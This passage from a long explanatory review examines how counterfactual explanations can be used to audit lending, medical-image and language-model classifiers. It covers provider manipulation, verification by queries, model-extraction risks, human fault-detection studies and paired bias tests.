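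With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this information, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues tested whether such an auditor could still notice deliberate restriction. They varied the model's seed in 50 pairs of runs and the counterfactual search's seed in another 50. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features than the unrestricted one, averaged over the same 500 people.

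An auditor who expected cherry-picking to lower quality would therefore have been wrong in a quarter of the comparisons. Removing some features can, by chance, lead DiCE's random variant to a simpler answer. The search seed affected the results more than the model seed, and the choice of DiCE method affected them most.

Besides measuring the quality of the explanations, an auditor can check which features they change. If the provider's search is restricted so that it never changes sex, a report on 500 people would contain no counterfactual that changes sex. An auditor who knew how often an unrestricted search does so could find that suspicious. The provider might answer that holding sex fixed is normal practice in recourse, so the auditor should ask in advance for a search that can change it.

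The most restricted auditor sees only the explanations, as could happen when refused applicants pool their letters or journalists collect them. Hinns and colleagues prove that this auditor cannot detect cherry-picking if nothing limits the possible models, methods and rankings. For any reported counterfactual, some model and some method would produce it, so the admissible set contains every possible counterfactual. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to rule out every better-ranked alternative, which is impossible from the letters alone.

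The letters can still reveal a threshold that conflicts with the rule. But the provider can say the difference comes from its counterfactual search, and an auditor who cannot query the model cannot refute this.

However, an auditor who knows what type of model the provider uses can sometimes detect a false statement. Suppose the provider says that its model is linear in income and gender, but the actual rule approves one gender only above €50,000 and the other only at or below €50,000. Counterfactuals will raise income for rejected applicants in the first group and lower it for those in the second. A linear model has a single weight on income, which would have to be positive for the first group and negative for the second, so the provider's description of the model and the two counterfactuals cannot all be true. Hinns and colleagues generalise this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension,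 which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. If the reported counterfactuals imply a pattern beyond the family's capacity, they cannot all have come from a model in that family.

This test catches careless false statements about the type of model, but it would miss a lender whose linear model penalises women, because that model's counterfactuals would fit a linear model perfectly.

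### Models that look fair to a standard search

A provider can also mislead the auditor while following its stated procedure exactly and reporting everything it finds. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). They trained neural networks that appeared to require equally large changes from two groups to reverse a refusal, although one group could have succeeded with much smaller changes that the search did not report. The size of a change here is the distance from the refused case to its counterfactual.

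In data on crime in American communities, the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues found that the average change needed for a favourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. An auditor comparing those two figures would see no problem, but a hidden route let the second group get the favourable prediction with a change of only 1.8, about a twentieth as large. In the other seven combinations of dataset and search method, the hidden route reduced the change needed by a factor of only 1.8 to 4.5.

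Ordinary checks would probably not have detected the manipulation. In the crime example, the manipulated network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for a normal one, and its counterfactuals looked realistic. Rerunning the provider's code with the same seed would have reproduced the reassuring figures.

All four search methods in the study improve a candidate step by step and can stop at a local minimum. An exact solver avoids this problem, so it should find the closer counterfactual if the auditor searches from the right starting cases. Slack and colleagues tested three simpler defences. One, adding random noise to the search's starting point, cut the largest gap from about 20-fold to 1.2-fold, but the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75%, which might attract attention. Another, using a smaller network, also reduced the gap, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was only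 72% accurate.

Their third defence was to reduce the number of features the search can change, which is risky in an audit if the forbidden feature is one of those excluded.

### Checking a counterfactual that the provider supplies

Supporters of counterfactual audits reply that auditors do not have to take the provider's word for anything they can check by querying the model. They need to know whether the model follows the intended rule, which is often easier to establish than whether the provider followed its own procedure.

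In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues consider audits of a dishonest provider. If every decision and explanation comes from a model other than the one the provider actually uses, the auditor cannot detect this through queries. But the provider may have to return true decisions because the auditor already has some, such as those in letters to real customers. The auditor can then test the counterfactuals.

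The auditor can check validity with one query, by submitting x′ and seeing whether the decision switches. To check that x′ is the nearest counterfactual, Yadav and colleagues propose sampling points closer to x than x′ is. If a sampled point x″ gets a different decision from x, the provider's claim was false. The auditor then replaces x′ with x″ and samples again in the smaller ball around x. Each replacement brings the estimate closer to the true counterfactual.

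Testing random points in the ball works well with few features and poorly with many. Suppose the model is linear and the provider reports a counterfactual in the same direction as the true one but twice as far away. With three features, about 16% of random points in the ball would expose the false claim. That share falls to about one in 130 with 20 features and about one in 14,500 with 50. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails in some cases and leave better methods to future work.

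An auditor with a written rule can usually avoid this sampling by querying the model at the rule's threshold or by restoring a forbidden feature to its original value. Both test the model directly, even if the reported counterfactual was not the nearest.

Verifying explanations can also take more samples than auditing without them. For anchors, the box-shaped explanations that Yadav and colleagues also studied, the auditor has to estimate what share of points in the box get the stated decision. Their bound implies that estimating this share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. Testing random pairs for a feature that affects one pair in a hundred takes about 300 pairs and needs no explanations, so Yadav and colleagues recommend that method when the provider is likely to lie.

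### Why it is hard to prove that nothing is closer

A single closer counterfactual refutes the claim that a given counterfactual is the nearest, but confirming the claim means showing that no closer input switches the decision. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what is known about how hard it is to decide whether any change of size at most k switches the decision.

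An algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time for a single linear model, a single decision tree or a monotone model, meaning the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The question is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU neurons and even for a combination of several linear classifiers, and it is NP-hard for models that add up many trees.

Finding a counterfactual can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. A small neural network can approve exactly the inputs that satisfy a list of conditions like "A or B or not C", where each letter is a yes-or-no feature. To find a counterfactual for a refused input, the auditor has to find a combination of features that satisfies every condition, or prove that no such combination exists to show that there is no counterfactual. No known method does either quickly for every such list.

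Settling for an approximate answer does not always help. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for yes-or-no inputs can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' loss within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. The result holds for nearest-neighbour models, sums of trees and networks with one hidden layer. An earlier result on ReLU networks concerns distance itself, measured as the sum of absolute changes. It rules out guaranteeing an approximation factor much smaller than the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, which is about 7 for a network with 1,000 neurons.

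These are worst-case results, and most of them assume yes-or-no or other discrete features. Artelt and colleagues suggest that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that require the best counterfactual. A regulator could therefore require lenders to use models whose counterfactuals an auditor can verify.

### Binding the provider before the audit starts

An auditor cannot tell from queries whether a provider is answering from a substitute model, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, which then answers the auditor's questions. The auditor still has to confirm that this is the model the provider uses, for example by comparing its outputs with decisions that real customers received.

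Hinns and colleagues want to limit the provider's choices in advance instead of trying to detect misuse afterwards. They recommend that providers disclose every setting, every relevant seed and the computing budget. The budget should be a number of model evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different machines. They also want fields such as banking to have shared standards for models, distances, search methods and reporting. If a method is random, a policy should fix the seeds or require results to be averaged over several seeds.

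Requiring the provider to use the same random seed for every applicant can make it much harder to select favourable explanations. Suppose each run of a random search has an even chance of changing an applicant's postcode. If the provider can choose a new seed for each applicant, it needs about two tries per person to keep postcode out of the report. If it must use one seed for 20 applicants, it needs about a million tries, assuming the outcomes are independent.

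But if the auditor announces the whole procedure before training, the provider could adapt its model to the search. Slack and colleagues' manipulation works best when the provider knows where the search will start. It is safer for the provider to commit to a model first and for the auditor to choose the seeds and applicants afterwards.

Cryptography can enforce this order without revealing the model. In ExpProof, a system that Yadav and colleagues presented in 2025, a cryptographic commitment hides the model's weights but prevents the provider from changing them later. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the recipient check that the provider computed the decision and explanation correctly from those weights, without seeing them. The provider and the recipient each contribute a number to the random parts of the method, so neither can choose the sample alone.

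ExpProof lets a provider prove that it correctly computed an explanation with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around an input. In tests on small neural networks, each proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to create and about 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes in size. A second version, which took 4.85 minutes per proof, first looks for a nearby input with the opposite decision by moving outwards in several random directions. This search is close to a counterfactual search, but the proof shows only that the provider ran it correctly. A closer input with the opposite decision may lie in a direction the search did not try.

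Proving that a counterfactual is valid should take less computation, because it requires evaluating the model only at x and x′, whereas the LIME tests used 300 sampled points. Proving that it is the nearest is harder. Yadav and colleagues note that the developer of a neural network can also prove a stability radius, a distance within which the decision never changes. If an applicant's proven radius were close to the distance to the reported counterfactual, the auditor would know that no other counterfactual could be much nearer.

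These proofs do not stop a provider from committing to a model that it trained to give harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of training. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes such proofs, which can show, for example, that a declared training procedure produced the model's parameters from a committed dataset. Someone would still have to inspect the declared procedure and data. The networks in the ExpProof tests had only two layers of 16 units, so the timings are weak evidence of how long proofs would take for large models.

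In *What If, But Privately*, Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025) describe another approach, which lets a user retrieve the nearest counterfactual from a database of accepted cases without revealing their own features to the provider. They designed the method to protect applicants' privacy, but it could also make it harder for the provider to recognise an auditor and tailor its answers. It does not prove that the database is complete or that its cases are genuine.

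### The provider's concern about copying

Providers often treat their models as trade secrets, and they object that counterfactuals help competitors copy them. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to study this, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. They sent inputs to neural networks, collected the decisions and counterfactuals, and trained copies on both. The table gives each copy's fidelity, which is how often it agreed with the original on test cases. In these results, the attacker knew the network's architecture and had similar data.

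| Dataset | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92.1% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 91.3% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 97.9% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

Asking for several counterfactuals per input improved the copies further. An attacker who knew nothing about the data distribution did worse, reaching 84% to 86% fidelity on the Adult dataset after 1,000 queries, but this was still higher than the fidelity of the copy trained on decisions alone.

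Counterfactuals don't account for all of the gap in the table. On COMPAS, an attacker without them reached 85% after trying several architectures. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that studies should measure how much the same attacker gains from explanations when prior knowledge and the number of queries stay fixed. Many studies also change the attack method, which makes the effect of the explanations hard to isolate. Oksuz et al. conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

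Several obvious defences offer limited protection. Aïvodji and colleagues say that monitoring for suspicious queries is unlikely to stop their attack, because it needs few queries and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Otto and colleagues show that robust counterfactuals only double the number of queries needed to copy a linear model exactly, because the attacker needs one ordinary decision in addition to each counterfactual. For the three-feature loan model, this means at most eight queries when distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes.

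Less precise counterfactuals may even help an attacker. When Khouna and colleagues tested two earlier attacks that train a copy of a model, both produced better copies from DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, apparently because DiCE's were more varied. Their own method, however, needs exact ones. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) examines differential privacy as a defence, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single training record. An auditor would have to allow for this noise when comparing a counterfactual with a rule.

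Refusing to supply counterfactuals does not remove the risk of model copying either, since anyone who can query the model can compute their own counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues include attacks of this kind, and *Cutpurse* (2026) studies the copying of models for tabular data without assuming that the provider supplies counterfactuals. The training data may also be at risk, because the distance to a counterfactual can help an attacker infer whether it included a particular person's record.

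A competitor might find a copy of the lender's model useful if it agrees with the original on 94% of applicants, but such a copy could easily miss a postcode penalty that affects 1% of decisions. An auditor needs precise answers to a few questions, such as whether the model approves this applicant at 37, and those answers reveal much less about the rest of the model. A lender can therefore limit what it releases to the public and still let an auditor ask these questions of a third party that holds the model.

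## Do counterfactuals expose real faults? Tests with people and with planted errors

An auditor who receives a truthful counterfactual still has to notice the fault it shows. An income threshold of 43 reveals the lender's postcode penalty only if the auditor compares it with the rule's threshold of 37. Researchers have studied this step by showing people explanations and counting the faults they catch. They have also trained models with a deliberate fault to see whether an explanation reveals it.

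Whether counterfactuals expose real faults depends mostly on what the auditor already suspects. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on postcode can change the postcode and query the model again, and experiments with planted faults show that such edits work well. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor has to read explanations until something looks wrong. There is less evidence that counterfactuals help with this, and it comes mainly from a study of a video game and an audit of skin-cancer classifiers.

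### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults judged decisions about credit cards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published it in February 2025. The experiment tested four kinds of explanation. None was a counterfactual, but the results are still relevant because one kind stated the model's thresholds, which a counterfactual also reveals.

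Each participant saw five hypothetical applications, each with a decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. Correct answers earned money. Two of the decisions were right, and three were mistaken refusals:

- **Wrong data.** The explanation listed a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- **Overreliance on one feature.** The algorithm looked only at debt-collection accounts and refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their available credit.
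- **Relevant feature ignored.** The algorithm refused someone who earned £280,000 without considering their income.

The researchers assigned each participant at random to one kind of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants. Another listed only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect. A third combined the two, and a fourth also included the decision rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces one such rule, which accepts an applicant whose debt-collection accounts and late payments in the last 24 months are both below 0.5.

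The table shows the share of participants who challenged each mistaken refusal.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Overreliance on one feature | Relevant feature ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data available | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Features considered | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Both combined | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Both combined, plus the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

About 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so they were not simply challenging every one. They caught the wrong data easily under every explanation, but seeing the decision rule made them worse at catching flawed logic. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, so the rule caused the drops of 12 and 5 percentage points. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. Yet 76% of those who saw the rule felt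 confident they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw only the data available.

A counterfactual could have the same effect. If the applicant earning £180,000 had read that they would have been accepted with no debt-collection accounts, they might have taken that as a good reason for the refusal. A search that allowed only income to change might have worked better. The algorithm was a decision tree that never checked income for either of the two high earners, so the search would have shown that no income was high enough to reverse their refusals, which is hard to mistake for sensible lending. The experiment did not test either version.

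The wrong-data case is closest to an audit with a written rule, because participants only had to notice that two values in front of them differed. In the other two cases, the algorithm followed its own logic, which served the lender's purpose badly, and participants had to supply their own standard for judging it. The results therefore support writing down the intended rule before reading any explanations.

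Each type of error appeared in only one application, so the differences between the columns may partly be due to the applicants rather than the errors. The list of available data also showed each applicant's income next to an average of about £43,000, which probably made the two high incomes stand out. The participants were members of the public imagining themselves as the applicant, and an auditor would have more time and training.

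### People looking for a flawed game-playing agent

Olson and colleagues (2021) tested counterfactuals on people in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents, programs that learn by trial and error, to play the video game Space Invaders. The player moves a green ship sideways, hides behind barriers and shoots at approaching aliens. One agent was normal, but for the other, the researchers masked the part of the screen that showed its own ship. The two agents had almost the same average score, so the scores did not reveal the flaw.

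Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor, then asked which agent it was and which object it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Participants then studied 20 counterfactuals, ten for each agent, and answered both questions again. Each counterfactual showed a moment from the game next to an altered version in which the agent would have acted differently, with the changes highlighted. A fixed procedure chose the moments, so the researchers could not pick the most revealing ones.

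Half of the participants saw altered images generated by a neural network. The other half saw real frames. To find these frames, the researchers searched a recording of 25 million steps for the most similar moment at which the agent had acted differently.

| Counterfactuals shown | Found the flawed agent from video alone | Found it after the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images (30 people) | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) |
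| Nearest real frames (30 people) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |

In the group that saw generated images, nobody named the exact flaw after watching the videos, but 60% did after seeing the counterfactuals. Guessing among the four objects would be right 25% of the time. The fall in the group that saw real frames could be due to chance, but those frames clearly didn't help much.

The real frames failed because they often differed too much from the original moment. Some had extra aliens, and others came from just after the game had restarted, so participants could not tell which difference mattered. In one, the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. The generated images stayed close to the original, and the ship never moved in those for the flawed agent, because the ship's position had no effect on the agent's actions. Closeness to the original mattered more than realism for finding this fault. In a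 separate test, 30 people rated the generated images less realistic than real frames, at 4.00 versus 4.97 out of 6.

The study probably overstates how well counterfactuals would work in an audit. Participants knew that one agent was faulty and had only four possible flaws to consider. The researchers also adjusted the image generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easy to see, which an auditor could not do without knowing which agent was flawed. Because one agent was always faulty, the study does not show how often people would see a fault in a sound one.

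### Confirming a fault the auditor already suspects

When the auditor can name the suspected feature, the test needs very little human judgement. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, planted a shortcut in classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Radiographers usually take chest X-rays from behind, with the patient standing. Patients too ill to stand are more often X-rayed from the front while lying down. A classifier could therefore learn to predict effusion from the view instead of the fluid.

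The researchers simulated ten strengths of correlation between view and effusion, with one classifier for each. They then used an image generator to redraw test scans as if taken from the other view, and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. It changed for 11% of scans when there was no planted correlation and for 47% when the correlation was strongest. Ordinary testing would have missed this, because the classifiers' AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with effusion above one without it, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten.

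This tests feature sensitivity rather than searching for the smallest change. It would not have found a shortcut such as a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, because nobody set the generator to change the label.

The 11% also matters because an auditor usually has only one classifier and no version known to be free of the shortcut. If redrawing the view changed 20% of the classifier's predictions, the auditor could not tell from that figure alone whether the classifier relied on the view or the generator had made mistakes. The auditor would also need a comparison classifier trained on balanced data, or a separate estimate of how often the edits go wrong.

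Xing and colleagues also added the redrawn scans to the training data to repair the fault. Under the strongest correlation, the prediction then changed for only 11.5% of scans, compared with 59.3% for a classifier trained without them. However, the training and the test both used generated changes of view, so the repaired classifier may have learned to ignore this generator's edits without fully learning to ignore the view. A test on real scans of the same patients from both sides would be more convincing.

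Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a much simpler edit in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three signals in the training images for one class: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the class linked with the signal. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal. This check is a counterfactual edit, and the researchers relied on it to decide which models were faulty, though they did not test counterfactual explanations.

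The explanations they did test were less reliable, even when the auditor knew what to look for. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction. For models that relied on the hospital tag, the heat maps did highlight the tag. But on hand X-rays, the heat maps of sound models also resembled the pattern expected of a faulty one, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61, where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. An auditor could easily conclude that a sound model was faulty. Editing the image avoids this false alarm, because adding the tag leaves a sound model's prediction unchanged.

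### Discovering a fault that nobody has named

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could find a planted fault. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible misleading signals. Participants saw heat maps, a score for how much the model relied on a given concept, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation at all.

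| Explanation | Median rating of the faulty model, participants not told | Median rating of the faulty model, participants told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Someone has to choose a concept before it can be scored, so concept scores are a way to confirm a suspicion.

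The explanations did have some effect on participants who knew nothing about the signals. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. But a 3 is neutral, and would probably not stop anyone from deploying the model. Seeing influential training images lowered the median to 3 for both models, so it made people more doubtful without helping them tell the two apart.

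*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, concluding that some of these methods may be effective. It proposes a measure for comparing how well explanations of any kind detect an unknown signal. Like the earlier study, it compares explanations from models with and without the fault. An auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare with, so the measure is better suited to choosing a method than to running an audit.

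The best evidence that counterfactuals can reveal faults no one has already named comes from dermatology. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two came from smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one was built to imitate the winner of a public competition. The audit later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

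The researchers used 100 photographs taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument and 92 taken with ordinary cameras. For each photograph, an image generator drew one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing which classifier had produced them or which version it called malignant. They recorded every difference they noticed, so nobody had to guess the faults beforehand. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers then grouped these notes into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new entries.

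The intended rule was medical practice, so the researchers used published research and expert opinion to compare each difference with how dermatologists use that feature. Much of what they found was reassuring. The most common difference for every classifier was how dark the lesion was, and most classifiers treated darker lesions as more likely to be melanoma, as a dermatologist would. One did the opposite on magnified images, which were missing from its training data.

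Other differences had no clear medical justification. Some classifiers responded to hair, brown spots or the texture of the skin around the lesion. Several responded to how pink the whole image was, which usually depends on the lighting or the camera. For the competition-style classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the magnified pairs.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked this finding without the image generator. They shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs with a standard formula and ran the classifiers again. Making the photographs pinker lowered the predicted probability of malignancy for one classifier and raised it for another, as it had in the counterfactuals. The largest effect was a fall of 0.17. The counterfactuals had suggested a fault that nobody had named, and this simple colour edit confirmed it. An auditor could use the same two steps on almost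 any model.

However, the audit does not show how many faults the dermatologists missed, because nobody had planted any. It also had no comparison group using a different kind of explanation. DeGrave and colleagues believe heat maps would have missed most of their findings, since colour and texture affect the whole image, but they did not test this with the dermatologists. They confirmed only pinkness by a separate edit, because they had no reliable way to change most other features one at a time.

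The method also takes a lot of work. Dermatologists took about half an hour to judge twenty pairs, so judging all 192 photographs for five classifiers would take each of them about 24 hours. Each of the ten image generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. The researchers also needed the classifiers' internal workings, which they extracted from the two apps' installation files. Some other developers refused to share their models.

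### Errors that generated images add

An auditor can edit an applicant's income without changing anything else on the application, but editing a photograph usually requires a second model, an image generator, which can make its own mistakes. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that an auditor may then be unable to tell whether a change reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the generator's tendencies.

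One such error is a change that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues found this risk in an earlier version of their method, which trained the generator to imitate real images that the classifier had given the desired result. If most of those images happened to show hair, the generator might add hair even when the classifier did not use it, and a dermatologist would then report a fault that did not exist. The new version only requires generated images to resemble real images in general, so training no longer encourages the generator to add features that do not affect the prediction.

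A generator can also change more than the auditor asked for. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check the redrawn scans for this. When their generator changed the view, the classifiers detected the new view in 99.6% of scans but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of that gap is due to errors in the checking classifier, but some redrawn scans may really show more or less fluid. A sound effusion classifier should change its prediction for those scans, and the audit would wrongly count this as reliance on the view. This could account for part of the 11% that appeared without any planted shortcut.

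Sometimes the requested change does not appear. When Xing and colleagues asked for a change in effusion, the checks found the change in 65.9% of scans. The rate was 99.1% with an older type of generator, but its images were much less realistic. If a classifier's prediction stays the same after such an edit, an auditor has to check that the edit worked before concluding that the classifier ignores effusion.

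Counterfactual images can also change several features together. In DeGrave and colleagues' audit, the skin around the lesion was often darker in the malignant versions, especially for the competition-style classifier, which had learned only from images of light skin. This could mean that the classifier treats darker skin as a sign of cancer, or that it responds to poor lighting. The generator can mix skin tone with lighting, so the images could not show which explanation was right. Either would be a serious fault, but they need different repairs. Delzer and Bender recommend changing only one concept in each counterfactual image and using a varied set of images to cover the other concepts, which would reduce this problem.

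Screening by experts removes some bad images. The dermatologists rejected those with visible flaws before the comparison began, and the researchers later dropped another 4% that the dermatologists could not assess. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that generators often produce anatomically impossible details, which a doctor has a good chance of spotting. Better generators make screening harder. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal scans from real ones. A realistic scan can still contain a change that is unrelated to the classifier's decision, and readers could not detect this from the scan's appearance.

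Kelly and colleagues avoid the generator altogether. Their method starts with a scan that the classifier considers healthy and works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier considers diseased.
2. Identify a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the "diseased" result.
3. Choose a small area of the healthy scan and move its pixels gradually towards the values found in step 2.
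4. If the result does not switch before the scan has changed too much, try a larger area.

The method always gives the same answer for the same settings, so a provider cannot rerun it with different random seeds to get another. An auditor can also restrict the changes to one part of the scan. Kelly and colleagues applied it to 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and reported that it changed the classifiers' predictions with smaller edits than generators needed.

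The resulting images may not look like any real disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this, because if a meaningless patch changes a model's prediction from "healthy" to "diseased", the model has a fault worth finding. But a patch of altered pixels may be harder to interpret than a realistic image. A dermatologist can describe a pinker photograph in words, and that description allowed DeGrave and colleagues to test the fault separately. Kelly and colleagues measured whether the prediction changed and how large the edit was, but did not test whether doctors found more faults with their images than with generated ones.

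## Checking language models with counterfactual edits

Editing a text, like editing a photograph, may change more than the auditor intended. A language model may receive a loan application as a letter, with no separate fields for income and postcode, so the auditor has to rewrite the letter to change either one. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same letter can get an approval on one try and a refusal on the next.

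Researchers tested text classifiers with small edits before today's chatbots existed. Contrast sets (2020) are test examples that experts altered slightly so that the correct answer changed. MiCE and Polyjuice (both 2021) used language models to write edits automatically.

### What counts as a small change

The distance between two texts can mean how many words differ or how much the meaning differs. Adding the single word "not" to "she has repaid the loan" reverses its meaning, whereas a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word. Researchers often measure differences in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

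The proportion of text changed and the similarity of the embeddings can disagree sharply. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten language models to edit texts just enough to change their own classification. The largest model, Qwen-2.5 72B, changed about 22% of the text in film reviews and 23% in short passages that did or did not imply a given statement. Yet embedding similarity was 0.97 out of 1 for the reviews and only 0.72 for the passages. The review embeddings barely changed, even though the edits were supposed to reverse the reviews' sentiment.

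Nobody can search every possible text, so an auditor can rarely prove that an edit is the smallest one that changes the model's output. This matters less when the intended rule forbids the model from using an attribute, because the edit then has to change only that attribute, whether or not it is the smallest.

Even swapping a name can fail this requirement. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely points to a single attribute. It may also suggest the person's education, income or citizenship. Audits often change other cues along with the name, which makes the result harder to interpret.

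In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical in each pair. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five language models estimated a salary for each version. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8% depending on the model.

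The researchers then swapped the phrases separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. When DeepSeek played an ordinary recruiter, the gap was 2.5%, with 1.5 points from the name, title and pronouns and 1.0 from the phrases. For GPT-4o-mini, the phrases raised the male estimate by 1.0%, and the name, title and pronouns had no statistically clear effect. An auditor who had only the combined edit would have reported a gender gap for GPT-4o-mini without knowing that it came from the phrases.

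Automatic checks can catch some bad edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one model is instructed to make only the requested change to the text, and it may mark an edit as impossible. A second model evaluates the result. Simple rules then check, for example, that the gender words match the edit and that the new text is between 0.75 and 1.30 times as long as the original.

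### A paired test with a neutral edit

Suppose a language model approves a borderline application 60% of the time, whatever the postcode. If the auditor asks once with each postcode, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although postcode has no effect. A single changed answer is therefore very weak evidence. An auditor can get much better evidence as follows:

1. Take a sample of applications. For each one, write a version with the suspect attribute changed and another with a neutral edit of about the same size.
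2. Submit every version several times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Calculate how often the model approves each version of each application.
4. For each application, subtract the approval rate after the neutral edit from the rate after the suspect edit. Average the differences over all applications.

Say the auditor takes 200 applications from unflagged postcodes and asks about each version ten times. The neutral edit substitutes another unflagged postcode.

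| Version | Approvals out of 2,000 answers | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,240 | 62.0% |
| Another unflagged postcode | 1,228 | 61.4% |
| Flagged postcode | 1,096 | 54.8% |

The flagged postcode lowers approvals by 6.6 percentage points compared with the neutral edit. To judge whether chance could explain this, the auditor looks at how much the difference varies between applications. If its standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is 25/√200, or about 1.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 10 points. The sample size is 200 applications rather than 2,000 answers because the ten answers about each applicant are not independent.

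Tests that compare averages can also miss an effect that helps some applicants and harms others. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes this pattern in résumé screening, where changing a candidate's name shifted scores in no consistent direction. The auditor should therefore also measure how much each applicant's approval rate changes in either direction, and compare that with the change after the neutral edit.

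Leaving out the neutral edit can change the conclusion. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeats a 2021 study that found racial disparities in language models' recommendations for treating pain. Five demographic effects were statistically significant, but in four of those cases neutral changes of wording also had a significant effect. A significant result on its own therefore does not establish bias. The models may still be biased, since the demographic edits could have had a larger effect than the neutral ones.

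Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off random sampling, but auditors still need a baseline. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that were supposed to be identical. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text may react to trivial rewording.

The same design works for features that should affect a model's output. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares edits that damage a paper's reasoning with edits that leave it sound. A reviewing model that follows its intended rule should lower its score only for the damaged version.

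### Forbidden attributes in hiring and lending

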